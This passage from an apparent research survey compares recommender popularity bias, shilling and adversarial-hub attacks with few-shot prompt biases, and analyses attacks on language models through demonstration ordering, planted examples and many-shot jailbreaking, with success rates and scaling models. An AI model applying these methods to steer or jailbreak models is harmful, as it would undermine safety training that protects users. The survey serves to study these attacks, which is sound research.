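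The model in the last row doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the vectors of frequent items still grew longer because they received more updates, not larger ones. Vector length added 20 percentage points to the top 1% of items' share of recommendations on Amazon, but less than 2 on MovieLens, where popular items made up half of the recommendations even without the effect of length. When Atamaniuk cancelled the immediate growth in length from each update to the item table, the share of relevant items that the model retrieved fell by roughly a fifth, so vector length helps the model find relevant items even though it also distorts the recommendations.

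Atamaniuk doesn't claim that this mechanism is the main cause of popularity bias, or that it is harmful in every system. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they don't describe most deep item towers. The experiments show that the mechanism can operate, but not how common it is in deployed systems.

### Three biases in few-shot prompts

The standard account of the biases in in-context learning is *Calibrate Before Use*, by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021). They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model four labelled film reviews in every possible order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced this instability to three biases.

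When a prompt had more examples of one class, the model predicted that class heavily even though the test set was balanced. This is called majority label bias. In a fact-retrieval task with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, but only 24.7% of the correct answers did.

Recency bias, the tendency to favour the labels of the demonstrations nearest the input, can outweigh the majority label. Given three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. In the fact-retrieval task, it repeated the first two example answers 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points too often, and the last two 14.3 and 16.1 points too often.

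Common-token bias is a model's preference for words that are frequent in its pretraining text. On a topic task with 14 equally common classes, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The frequency of a label word on the web correlated (0.67) with how often the model chose it.

Zhao and colleagues found that the combined effect is usually a simple shift in the output probabilities. For one sentiment prompt, raising the probability threshold for answering "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy, because the model already separated the reviews well and the bias had only shifted the best threshold.

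### Unbalanced and reversed prompts

Yu and Ananiadou used their two-tower hypothesis to explain the first two biases. For majority labels, they started with prompts containing two "bar" demonstrations followed by two "foo" demonstrations, and deleted the last "foo". In both Llama-7B and GPT-J, the total attention to "foo" positions fell in the heads that promote "foo", and the total attention to "bar" positions rose in the heads that promote "bar". They proposed that a label's influence depends on the total attention at its positions, which is larger for a label with more demonstrations. In the label-share model, with equal scores, the deletion lowers the share of "foo" from one half to one third.

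This test is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Softmax weights add up to one, so removing a demonstration almost has to lower the total weight for its label. The deleted demonstration was also the nearest one to the input, so the test changed position as well as number. In another experiment, which avoids the second problem, Yu and Ananiadou built balanced prompts in random order, with "foo" always the right answer, and removed a random demonstration of one label or the other. Accuracy generally fell when a "foo" was missing and rose when a "bar" was missing. Averaged over the five datasets, the two changes added up to about 14 percentage points in Llama and 5 in GPT-J.

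For recency, the researchers reversed the order of the two pairs, which moved attention from "foo" to "bar". They proposed that position has two effects. In the shallow layers, it affects how much of the near and far demonstrations mixes into the query. In the in-context heads, it adds to the scores of later demonstrations. In the label-share model, the single negative review would outweigh three positive ones only if its position gave it an advantage above ln 3, or about 1.10.

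When Yu and Ananiadou removed the position term from the in-context heads, attention to the near demonstrations fell and attention to the far ones rose, as they predicted. But the original and reversed prompts still produced different attention, a difference they attribute to the shallow layers. The spread of accuracy across four demonstration orders fell by only 23% in Llama and 11% in GPT-J, so most of the order effect must come from something other than the position term in these heads.

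### Measurements on newer models

Order still matters in newer models, though the typical effect is small. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5-nano, with ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.25 across different sets. In GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. These figures are not comparable with the 39-point range that Zhao and colleagues found, because a standard deviation over ten random orders is a poor guide to the worst possible order.

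Adding demonstrations helps only on some tasks. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), the variation in results between five random orders stayed low on classification tasks as the prompt grew, but increased on reasoning tasks. Recency bias also persists. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026), later demonstrations had a disproportionate influence in every model that demonstrations affected at all.

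A balanced prompt doesn't guarantee balanced answers. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on prompts with equal numbers of examples for each of two labels. With eight demonstrations in alternating order, Llama-3 gave the same label at least 80% of the time for 13 of the 18 label pairs whose answers they could parse, and Qwen3.5 did so for 7 of 20. When the labels were "circle" and "square", all five models almost always answered "circle". For ten pairs, Guo and Yuan kept the same film reviews and changed only the label words. "Strong" and "weak" worked in every model, while "kind" and "cruel" failed in four of the five. A model that always gives one label still scores 50% on a balanced test, the same accuracy expected from random guessing.

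In 33 of 45 such failures, the model leaned towards the label it preferred when the prompt had no demonstrations. It leaned towards the more frequent label word in only 7 of the 14 cases where the two words differed clearly in frequency. So the preference comes from the model's weights, as Zhao and colleagues argued, but word frequency explains less of it than their account suggests.

Guo and Yuan used one fixed prompt template throughout, which may partly explain the size of these failures. With the ordinary labels "positive" and "negative" in alternating order, Llama-3 classified only about half of the reviews correctly, whereas the much older GPT-3 reached 93% on the same dataset in its best order.

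*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) also traces stable preferences to pretraining. It calls a bias deep if the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded, such as repeatedly choosing the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly. In Olmo-3-7B, most deep bias was present before any instruction training. Further fine-tuning reduced it by only 4.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for biases that depended on the wording.

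The largest models seem less affected, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from varying the order of answer options, not of demonstrations. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer in multiple-choice questions to each of four letters in turn, and compared accuracy at the best and worst letters. Without demonstrations, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Five demonstrations widened it to 56.9 for the small model and narrowed it to 2.2 for GPT-5.2. But the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters, grew from 1.6 to 10.1. One possible reason is that some letters were correct more often than others in the demonstrations, which would make this a form of majority label bias. The position of the answer had almost no effect on DeepSeek models that reasoned at length before answering.

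### The closest match to popularity

Majority label bias comes from the label counts in one prompt and disappears with that prompt, whereas a recommender learns popularity in training, stores it in its parameters and applies it to every user. A two-tower recommender also scores each item separately, so a hundred similar items each keep their own score. Majority label bias arises because the weights of demonstrations with the same label are added together.

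Common-token bias is closer to popularity bias than majority-label bias is, because it is also in the weights and affects predictions even without any demonstrations in the prompt. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction, classing majority and recency bias as contextual and the preference for frequent tokens as intrinsic to the model.

A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final state with that word's vector, much as a two-tower model scores items. Training normally compares the right word with the entire vocabulary, so every word is a candidate at every step, but common words are the right answer far more often. This resembles the uniform negatives at Twitter. The parallel is an inference, and the weak effect of word frequency in Guo and Yuan's results counts against it as a full explanation.

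Even if the parallel holds, it doesn't support the claim about attention heads. Guo and Yuan found that Llama-3's preference for one label over the other stayed near zero through the middle layers and emerged only in the last few. Popularity bias may help predict which wrong label a model leans towards, but it is little help in predicting which demonstration the heads will favour. Atamaniuk's mechanism has no counterpart within a prompt either, because nothing trains a demonstration's key while the model is answering.

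Recency bias has no counterpart in plain two-tower scoring, where the catalogue has no order. In recommenders, "position bias" usually refers to users clicking on whatever appears near the top of a list. A better comparison is a sequential recommender, which computes the user vector from an ordered history of actions, so recent actions can affect it more than old ones. This resembles the half of Yu and Ananiadou's explanation in which nearby demonstrations alter the query in the shallow layers. The position term in the deeper heads acts directly on each match and has no such equivalent.

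### Key length and the first token

If vector length worked inside a language model as it does in a recommender, a demonstration with a long key vector could attract attention without being relevant. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) measured key lengths in Qwen2.5-7B and found that they vary widely within each layer and that their median is substantially larger in deeper layers. The paper, however, treats length as a real part of relevance.

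A longer key doesn't always attract more attention, because lengthening a key that has a negative score makes the score more negative. Doubling the length of a key that scores −1 changes its score to −2 and reduces its weight before normalisation from 0.37 to 0.14. *KeyDiff* (2025) reports that the scores of most keys are small and almost always negative, and that variation in length affects them less than direction does.

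An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention whatever the text is about. It is the clearest case of attention without relevance. Gu, Pang and colleagues found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) that the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average in 99% of the heads in a Llama 3 model. Its keys were much shorter than those of other tokens, but they attracted attention because they pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries. *SinkRouter* (2026) and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also explain sinks by direction.

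Like a popular item, an attention sink matches almost every query, but it contributes little to the output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that sinks' value vectors are 3 to 10 times shorter than typical ones in the same head. An attacker who made a demonstration attract attention as a sink does would also need it to carry a strong label signal. These measurements cover general text or the first token, and do not isolate the label positions that matter in a few-shot prompt. The case for a length attack on demonstrations is therefore weak, though the attack has not been tested.

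### What honest examples offer an attacker

An attacker may be able to choose or arrange demonstrations without writing false ones. Every label would then be correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

An attacker who controls the mix of labels can exploit majority label bias by supplying more examples of the preferred class. The effect is probably largest on borderline inputs. In the sentiment prompt with the ideal threshold of 0.68, the bias was ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75 in log-odds. A shift of that size reverses an answer only if the model's evidence for it is weaker than 0.75. An operator can also detect an unbalanced prompt by counting the labels.

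Order is harder to check, because a prompt can have equal numbers of each label and still end with two examples of the attacker's choice. In Zhao and colleagues' test, two positive reviews followed by two negative ones strongly biased GPT-3 toward "negative". But models don't always favour the last label. With the labels "ancient" and "modern", Guo and Yuan found that Llama-3 favoured "ancient" when the classes alternated and "modern" when the same examples were grouped by class. Some models also became less likely to predict a label when it had both the extra example and the last position. An attacker would therefore need to test orders on the target model or a close copy.

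In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how well reordering demonstrations works as an attack. They gave Llama-3-8B between two and six honest demonstrations on two text-generation tasks, with 100 inputs per task. The attack succeeded if a new order lowered an answer's score to half the average over all orders, or less. When they tried every order, the attack succeeded on more than 50% of the inputs in one task and more than 80% in the other. A small network trained to propose harmful orders came close to these rates.

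These rates count any sufficiently bad answer as a success, so they don't measure how well an attacker can steer the model to a particular answer. The exhaustive search also needed the correct answer to score each attempt, and with six demonstrations it had 720 orders to try for every input. An attacker who must fix one order in advance would probably do worse. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the best order for one mathematics dataset was no better than a random order on another, and harmful orders may transfer just as poorly.

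An attacker who can't change the label words can make little direct use of common-token bias, although it indicates which wrong answers would be easiest to produce. The bias can also block the attack. For some label pairs, Guo and Yuan found that none of the four arrangements they tried moved the model away from the word it was biased toward.

Popularity bias itself could matter if a retriever selects the demonstrations. A retriever may learn to favour stored examples that were useful for many training inputs, and an attacker could then submit correctly labelled examples that resemble the favoured ones. Longer vectors probably don't cause this preference. Most retrievers encode all examples with shared parameters, which breaks a condition of Atamaniuk's theorem, and ranking by cosine ignores vector length.

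## Shilling attacks and demonstrations added in bulk

A shilling attack injects fake user profiles into a recommender to promote or demote an item. It corresponds to the volume route in language models, in which an attacker adds many ordinary demonstrations bearing the label they want. Researchers have studied shilling for more than twenty years and measured how its effect grows with the number of fake profiles. Most of the comparable evidence for demonstrations comes from jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries to make a language model comply with requests it was trained to refuse for safety reasons.

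### The parts of a fake profile

A fake profile, like a real one, is a list of ratings. It includes the target item, which gets the highest rating if the attacker wants to promote it. Filler items make the profile resemble that of an ordinary user. In some attacks, the profile also includes selected items that a certain audience is known to like, and the attacker rates these highly alongside the target. The four classic attacks differ in how they choose and rate the items other than the target.

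| Attack | Ratings besides the target | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Filler rated at random around the average of all ratings | The overall average and spread |
| Average | Filler rated around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | A few very popular items at the top rating, plus random filler | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Items that one group likes at the top rating, plus filler at the lowest | A few items that the group likes |

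Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested the random and average attacks. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users to a set of about a million film ratings by 7,463 people. Each fake user rated every film and gave the top rating to 22 targets. The recommender predicted a person's rating of a film from the 20 most similar users who had rated it:

prediction(u, i) = r̄ᵤ + Σᵥ w(u, v) · (r(v, i) − r̄ᵥ) / Σᵥ |w(u, v)|

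Here w(u, v) is the correlation between the ratings of user u and neighbour v, r(v, i) is the neighbour's rating of film i, and r̄ is a user's average rating. A fake user affects the prediction by becoming one of the neighbours.

With 25 average-attack profiles, equal to 0.3% of the real users, predictions for the target films rose by 1.03 points on a five-point scale. With 100 profiles they rose by 1.30, so quadrupling the number of fake users increased the effect by only about a quarter. This may be because the recommender used at most 20 neighbours, and once fake users filled those places, adding more couldn't help. The random attack raised predictions by 0.50 points with 25 profiles and 0.83 with 100. Before the attack, a user's top 40 recommendations contained 0.57 target films on average, and 100 average-attack profiles raised that to about 11.5. Yet the recommender's average error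 never grew by more than 0.023 points, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would probably not have noticed the attack.

Another common design, item-based filtering, was harder to attack. It predicts a rating from the same user's ratings of similar films, so the attacker has to make two films look alike. Adding 100 average-attack profiles moved its predictions by 0.47 points, while 100 random-attack profiles moved them by 0.07. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, designed the segment attack for item-based filtering. They defined horror fans as users who had given a 4 or 5 to three of five well-known horror films, and built profiles that gave those films and the target the top rating. The attack promoted the target far more among horror fans than among users in general, and it worked better when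 they defined the group more narrowly.

### Optimised profiles

Later attackers choose the fake ratings by optimisation. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write this as one problem inside another:

choose D_fake to maximise A(θ*), where θ* minimises L(D_real, D_fake)

L is the recommender's training loss on the real and fake data together, θ* is the set of parameters that training produces, and A measures how well those parameters achieve the attacker's goal. The hard part is working out how changing one fake rating would change θ*.

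Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, solved this approximately for matrix factorisation, assuming an attacker who knows the data, the algorithm and its settings. When training ends, the gradient of the loss is zero, and this condition links each item's vector to the fake ratings. If every vector is a single number, one fake rating r moves the item's vector v at the rate

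∂v/∂r = u / (λ + Σ uᵢ²)

where u is the fake user's vector, λ is a constant that keeps vectors small, and the sum covers everyone who rated the item. If λ and every u equal 1, the rate is 0.1 for an item with nine raters and 0.01 for one with 99. Unpopular items are therefore easier to push, and each extra fake rating does less than the one before. The label-share model has a similar kind of dilution, since every demonstration adds to its denominator.

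In tests on MovieLens ratings, the optimised profiles changed a target film's predicted rating more than the same proportion of random profiles did. The most damaging profiles rated films chosen uniformly at random, which real people don't do, and a statistical test detected them. Li and colleagues also made profiles that imitated real users' choices. These did slightly less damage but were not significantly different from real users on the same test.

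Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a recommender that combines a dot product with a neural network. They trained their own copy, adjusted it to behave as if the attack had already succeeded, and gave each fake user the filler items that this copy scored highest. On a MovieLens set of 943 users, films with fewer than six ratings appeared in nobody's top ten before the attack. Adding fake users equal to 1% of the real ones put such a film in the top ten for 0.19% of real users, and adding 5% put it there for 2.06%, so five times as many fake users had about eleven times the effect. The random attack, also with 5% fake users, put the film in the top ten for 0.25% of real users. Adding more filler items to each profile didn't reliably help, and on this dataset the attack worked best with 20.

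Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed the attack in *IndirectAD* to need fewer fake accounts. They take 1% of users as the usual minimum, which is 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users, though Lam and Riedl influenced an older type of recommender with 0.3%. The attack adds a trigger item, which is easier to promote to the intended audience than the target item. To choose the trigger, the attacker trains a substitute recommender on public data, tries one round of optimisation on each candidate, and picks the one whose promotion improves most. The fake profiles then include both the trigger and the target. A recommender trained on them learns to associate the two, so the target benefits from the trigger's appeal.

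Mao and colleagues tested an attack on Amazon book data. Ten fake users, or 0.1% of the users in the attacker's part of the data, put the target in the top 20 for 1.14% of a group with similar tastes. Five fake users did so for 0.38%. An earlier attack with the same numbers of fake users reached nobody in that group. When Mao and colleagues chose the audience at random, their attack's figures fell to 0.40% and 0.01%.

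These effects are small in absolute terms. All the results for the group with similar tastes are multiples of 0.0952%, which suggests that the group had about 1,050 members and that the stronger attack reached 12 of them. On MovieLens, one fake user raised the target's figure from 5.82% to 6.20%, but two runs with no attack differed by more than this increase. Mao and colleagues caution that a real platform would have account checks and fraud detection, which their experiments largely leave out.

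### From fake profiles to planted examples

The parts of a shilling attack roughly correspond to parts of a prompt. This correspondence is inferred, and it is closer for some parts than for others.

A fake profile corresponds to one planted demonstration. This conflicts with the two-tower comparison, in which a fake user would be a fake input. Lam and Riedl's nearest-neighbour recommender is a closer match. It predicts a rating by averaging the neighbours' ratings, giving more weight to more similar neighbours. An attention head also computes a weighted average, with demonstrations in place of neighbours and label information in place of ratings. But ordinary attention has no equivalent of the recommender's 20-neighbour limit, and a profile can promote many items at once while a demonstration usually has one label.

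The target item corresponds to the target label. A shilling attack succeeds if the item appears anywhere in the top ten or twenty out of thousands, whereas the target label has to rank first, though usually among only a few. The label may also be a word that the model is already biased towards or against, as Guo and Yuan found.

Filler corresponds to the ordinary content of the example, such as the text of a film review. Both make the planted material similar enough to receive some weight. Almost any combination of ratings could be someone's honest taste, but a warm review labelled "negative" looks wrong to anyone who reads it. A language model also processes the whole text in context, while a recommender of this kind treats filler as separate entries in a table.

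A bandwagon attack would use examples that resemble many possible inputs, and a segment attack would use examples that resemble the input the attacker expects. For a segment attack, getting the class right may be enough, since Gao and Gao's same-class replacements changed the answer so little. Making small edits to an existing example so that it matches better is a different attack, closer to the affinity route.

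IndirectAD's trigger item also has a counterpart in demonstrations. An example's text acts as the trigger by matching the input, and the label that comes with it is the target. A recommender has to learn the link between trigger and target from many profiles, but each demonstration already pairs the two.

### What the volume route predicts

Suppose a prompt has two "foo" examples with a score of 1.0 and two "bar" examples with a score of 0.5. In the label-share model, the share of "foo" is

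2e^1.0 / (2e^1.0 + 2e^0.5) = 5.44 / (5.44 + 3.30) = 0.62

so the answer is "foo". With four "bar" examples the share falls to 5.44 / (5.44 + 6.59) = 0.45 and the answer becomes "bar", although each "bar" example still matches the input less well than each "foo" example does. Three would not be enough, because the share of "foo" would be 0.52.

Under this model, if nothing else changes, each doubling of the planted examples adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds of the attacker's label. The log-odds therefore keep rising, but each added example raises them by less than the one before. Researchers could test this directly by flipping the labels of more and more demonstrations and recording when the language model's answers follow the flipped labels.

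*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) found that prompts with many examples can override biases from pretraining, unlike prompts with only a few. This matters for flipped labels because what a model learned about "positive" in pretraining will work against a prompt that reverses its meaning. The finding fits the volume route if that prior learning acts like a fixed number of honest examples that the attacker has to outweigh. But an attacker doesn't always need many corrupted demonstrations, since Jiao and colleagues lowered accuracy by corrupting one in eight.

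### Many-shot jailbreaking

The best-known evidence on large numbers of planted examples is *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024). They filled prompts with invented exchanges, sometimes hundreds, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then added a new request at the end. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256, with compliance measured by a classifier. On yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on every model tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The attacker needed programming access to the model, because ordinary chat services don't let users insert invented exchanges.

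Anil and colleagues described the effect with a power law:

−E[log P(n)] = C · n^(−α) + K

P(n) is the probability of a given harmful response after n examples, C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the examples take effect, and K is a floor. With the illustrative values C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the typical probability is 14% after 4 examples, 37% after 16, 61% after 64 and 78% after 256. The same kind of law described harmless tasks such as trivia and common-sense questions, which suggests that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning.

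In its basic form, the label-share model can't describe this attack. All the examples show compliance, so the attacker's share is 1 as soon as there is one example. Safety training has to enter as a constant resistance R, measured in the weight of one example:

P(m) = m / (m + R)

With R = 50, five examples give a probability of 9% and 256 give 84%. The negative log-probability is ln(1 + R/m). When m is much larger than R, this is close to R/m, a power law with an exponent of 1. More safety training would increase R, so the attacker would need more examples, but the exponent would stay the same.

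Anil and colleagues found this pattern when they tracked models through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training made the attack harder at the start but did not reduce the exponent. However, the exponent was larger in larger models from the Claude 2.0 family, and the label-share model allows only one long-run value for it. That model can therefore explain how training delays the attack, but not why some language models learn faster from the examples.

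### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law in a newer open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But *PANDAS* (2025), which mainly tested open models of about 8 billion parameters, found that adding examples doesn't always make a jailbreak more effective. The paper suggests that safety training on attacks of a particular length could cause effectiveness to dip. A model that handles long prompts poorly might also fail to use all the examples.

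Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, varied both the number of harmful examples and their proportion, so the two effects can be separated. They tested models that accept images as well as text, and counted an attack as successful if the response was harmful. The table gives attack success rates for examples with altered images.

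| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.8% | 19.7% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 16.6% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 30.6% | 35.1% | 40.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 33.6% | 39.3% | 49.2% |
| 6 | 2 | 36.2% | 39.6% | 52.4% |
| 8 | 0 | 44.5% | 47.1% | 57.7% |
| 12 | 0 | 52.2% | 55.5% | 65.0% |

Neither the proportion of harmful examples nor their number can explain these results alone. When all the examples were harmful, success on GPT-5.4 still rose from 33.6% with four examples to 52.2% with twelve. Adding four harmless examples to four harmful ones lowered success in all three models, although the number of harmful examples stayed the same. The drop in GPT-5.4 was only 3 points, so harmless examples seem to dilute the attack less than they would if every example had equal weight. Two harmful examples among six harmless ones had almost no effect.

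Additional examples also have diminishing effects. In GPT-5.4, the first four harmful examples raised the log-odds of success by 0.99, the next four by 0.46 and the last four by 0.31. The label-share model with a constant resistance predicts 0.69 for the step from four to eight and 0.41 for the step from eight to twelve. These predicted increases shrink roughly as the observed ones do, but they are too large. Zhang and colleagues propose a different formula, in which every example adds evidence for a "harmful mode" of the model. If each example added the same amount and the mode decided the outcome, all three steps would be equal. Three steps are too few to give either formula strong support, and averaging over easy and hard requests could also make the steps shrink.

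Model size matters less than the table of older results might suggest. Going from no examples to twelve raised the success rate by 35 percentage points in the smallest Qwen model (2 billion parameters) and by 41 in the largest (30 billion). The largest model had the lower success rate both with no examples and with twelve. These results are broadly consistent with Anil and colleagues' finding that larger models learn faster from the examples.

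Zhang and colleagues had adversarially altered the images in the examples used in these tests. With the number of examples fixed, stronger alterations raised success on GPT-5.4 from 39.9% to 53.7%. The tests therefore show how adding more examples strengthens an attack that already benefits from altered images.

Variety also helps, which is hard to reconcile with a segment attack. On GPT-5.4, eight image examples from one category of harm gave a success rate of 31.0%, while eight from different categories gave 46.1%. Anil and colleagues had found something similar on Claude 2.0. When the final request involved deception, examples from only the discrimination category failed, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as the matched baseline.

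The narrow set's failure fits the comparison, because a segment attack also has little effect outside its segment. But the varied set succeeded even though none of its examples came from the requested category, which doesn't fit. Similarity could still play some part, since a varied set is more likely to contain something close to the request by chance. But the result is easier to explain if the model infers a general rule, such as complying with every request, as in the function-vector account of in-context learning.

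### Pooled ratings and single prompts

Fake profiles and planted demonstrations differ most in where they act and for how long. A matrix-factorisation or neural recommender learns from fake profiles when it trains on all users' data. The profiles take effect after the next training run, can affect every user, and may keep doing so until the operator removes them and retrains the model. A planted demonstration takes effect immediately, but only in prompts that contain it.

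This makes the percentages hard to compare. The 0.1% in IndirectAD is a fraction of all the users in a training set, while one planted example among eight is 12.5% of the demonstrations. IndirectAD's success with so few accounts doesn't imply that one bad demonstration in a thousand would matter. In the label-share model, if the other 999 were honest and had equal scores, that demonstration would need a score advantage above ln 999, or about 6.91, to outweigh them.

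Fake profiles are also harder to test than planted demonstrations. The attacker has to estimate how a profile will affect the recommender after training, usually by training a substitute model many times. To test a demonstration, the attacker only has to run the language model and read the answer. But one set of fake profiles reaches a recommender's whole user base through training, whereas the attacker of a language model has to get the demonstrations into each prompt.

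Nearest-neighbour recommenders fall between the two. Lam and Riedl's recommender has no network to train and looks up similar users in a shared set of ratings, so a fake profile can affect any user whose neighbourhood it enters. A planted example has a similar reach when an operator puts the same demonstrations before every request. A shared store from which a retriever selects demonstrations is even closer to the nearest-neighbour design, because a planted example has an effect only when the retriever selects it.

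## Hubs in embedding space and demonstrations that capture attention

The affinity route depends on a planted example that matches the input unusually well. If the attacker doesn't know the input in advance, the example must match almost any input. Vector search has items like this, called hubs, which can arise naturally or be created deliberately.

### How a point becomes a neighbour of thousands

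Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, studied hubness through the k-occurrence of a point, which is the number of times it appears among the k nearest neighbours of other points. Every point has k nearest neighbours, so the average k-occurrence is also k. In data with hubs, a few points have a far higher count and most have a low one. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, measure this imbalance by the skewness of the counts:

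skewness = (1/n) Σ ((Nₖ(xᵢ) − μ) / σ)³

Here Nₖ(xᵢ) is the k-occurrence of point i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all n counts. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero. With k = 10, Nielsen and colleagues call a point a hub if its count is at least 100.

Hubs are mainly a problem in high-dimensional spaces, where distances become nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with random points from a standard Gaussian distribution. In 300 dimensions, most pairs were about 25 apart and none was closer than 20. A point slightly nearer the centre than the rest can then become the nearest neighbour of many others without being close to any of them.

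In this distribution, a point at distance r from the centre has an average squared distance of d + r² from the other points, where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 300, r² is usually close to 300, so a typical distance is √600, or 24.5. About 2% of points have an r² of 250 or less. At r² = 250, the typical distance falls to √550, or 23.5. This point is only 4% closer to the average query, but that is a full standard deviation, since distances between random pairs have a standard deviation of about 1. In three dimensions, a central point gains much less, because most points in a large data set have another neighbour very close by.

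A similarity-based recommender suggests some items, called hubs, repeatedly and never suggests others. Cosine similarity doesn't prevent this, because hubs can form from direction alone. Hubs can also form without skewed ratings or retraining, so hubness is one of the recommender failures most likely to carry over to attention heads.

### A hub built from 100 captions

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, made hubs on purpose. They attacked search systems that place text, images and sound in one vector space, so that a caption can find a picture. The attacker starts with any image, such as an advertisement, and changes its pixels slightly. The picture keeps its visible content, but its vector moves towards the average query:

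**c** = (1/n) Σ **q**ᵢ / ‖**q**ᵢ‖

If the image has a vector **v** of length one, its average cosine similarity to the n queries is **v** · **c**. Pointing **v** along **c** therefore gives the highest possible average, and the attacker doesn't have to fit each query separately.

An altered image's high average similarity to captions is useful only if it exceeds the similarity between a caption and its correct image. In ImageBind, one of the encoders tested, images had an average similarity of 0.311 to their own captions. The altered images averaged 0.392 with captions in general, so on average they were closer to a caption than the correct image was.

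The main test used the MS COCO data set, with 5,000 images and 25,000 captions as queries. If every image ranked first equally often, each would rank first for five captions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. An adversarial hub that Zhang and colleagues built from 100 random captions ranked first for 21,136. The hub reduced the share of captions that returned a correct image first from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share that returned a correct image in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. By analogy, a retriever that fetches eight demonstrations would probably still return mostly good ones, with the attacker's example ranked first.

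For this result, the attacker needed the encoder's weights, 100 captions from the same source as the users' queries, and permission to add one image to the collection, but did not need to know what else the collection contained. Relaxing the first two assumptions changed the result substantially.

| What the attacker had | Captions for which the hub ranked first |
|---|---|
| The weights and 100 captions from the same source | 85.1% |
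| The weights and captions written for videos | 35.8% |
| The weights and captions written for sound clips | 10.6% |
| Other models, one with almost the same image encoder | 76.9% |
| Other models, none with a similar architecture | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Up to 100,000 test queries to the target model | 0.7% to 5.0% |

Hubs can also be selective. A hub aimed at captions containing a chosen word succeeded, on average, on 28.6% of those captions and 0.2% of captions in general. A hub aimed at a cluster of captions with similar meanings ranked first for all of them and for 8.6% of captions in general. This resembles a segment attack on a recommender, except that the attacker picks the targets by their position in the vector space.

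Image-to-image search was harder to attack. On a collection of 200 bird pictures, an ImageBind hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, though it reached the top ten for 87.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because vectors cluster by type, images with images and text with text. Two random images had an average similarity of 0.292, compared with 0.014 for a random image and text. A score high enough to rank first in a text search may therefore be too low to rank first in an image search.

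Demonstration retrievers usually compare text with text, often through a shared encoder, so they are closer to the harder case. The attacker also has to change whole words or characters, which allows less fine control than changing pixels. An attention head computes its queries and keys with different matrices, so it is closer to the easier case. These experiments don't directly support extending the results to either retrievers or attention heads.

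### Keys that most queries prefer

The softmax in an attention head limits the total attention each query can give, but one key can still receive the most attention from any number of queries. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls a key dominant if this happens consistently across many different queries, which is close to the definition of a hub. However, the paper applies the term to features learned from a model's internal activity, not to prompt tokens.

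Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in the last step of language models, where the model scores possible next words. They ran five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each on 50,000 short fragments from each of three text collections. For every model and collection, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations of more than 10,000 fragments. These hubs were common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, and were often the correct continuation. On one collection, the model Pythia's first choice was correct for 39% of fragments when it was a hub and 28% when it was not. Like common-token bias, these hubs involve the output layer, not the matching of inputs to demonstrations.

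They did not measure the match between queries and keys. In a footnote, they say they expect no harmful hubs there because the only possible neighbours are earlier tokens in the text, which are meaningful if the text is. However, an attacker can write meaningless text.

Other measurements suggest that such a key could exist. *KeyDiff* reports that most keys in a head point in nearly the same direction, as do most queries, and that the two average directions point away from each other, which keeps most scores low. A key that pointed towards the average query would outscore the rest for almost every query, just as the altered images did. Mazaré and colleagues also found that some clusters of keys in one head of a Llama 3 model attracted up to 10% of all queries.

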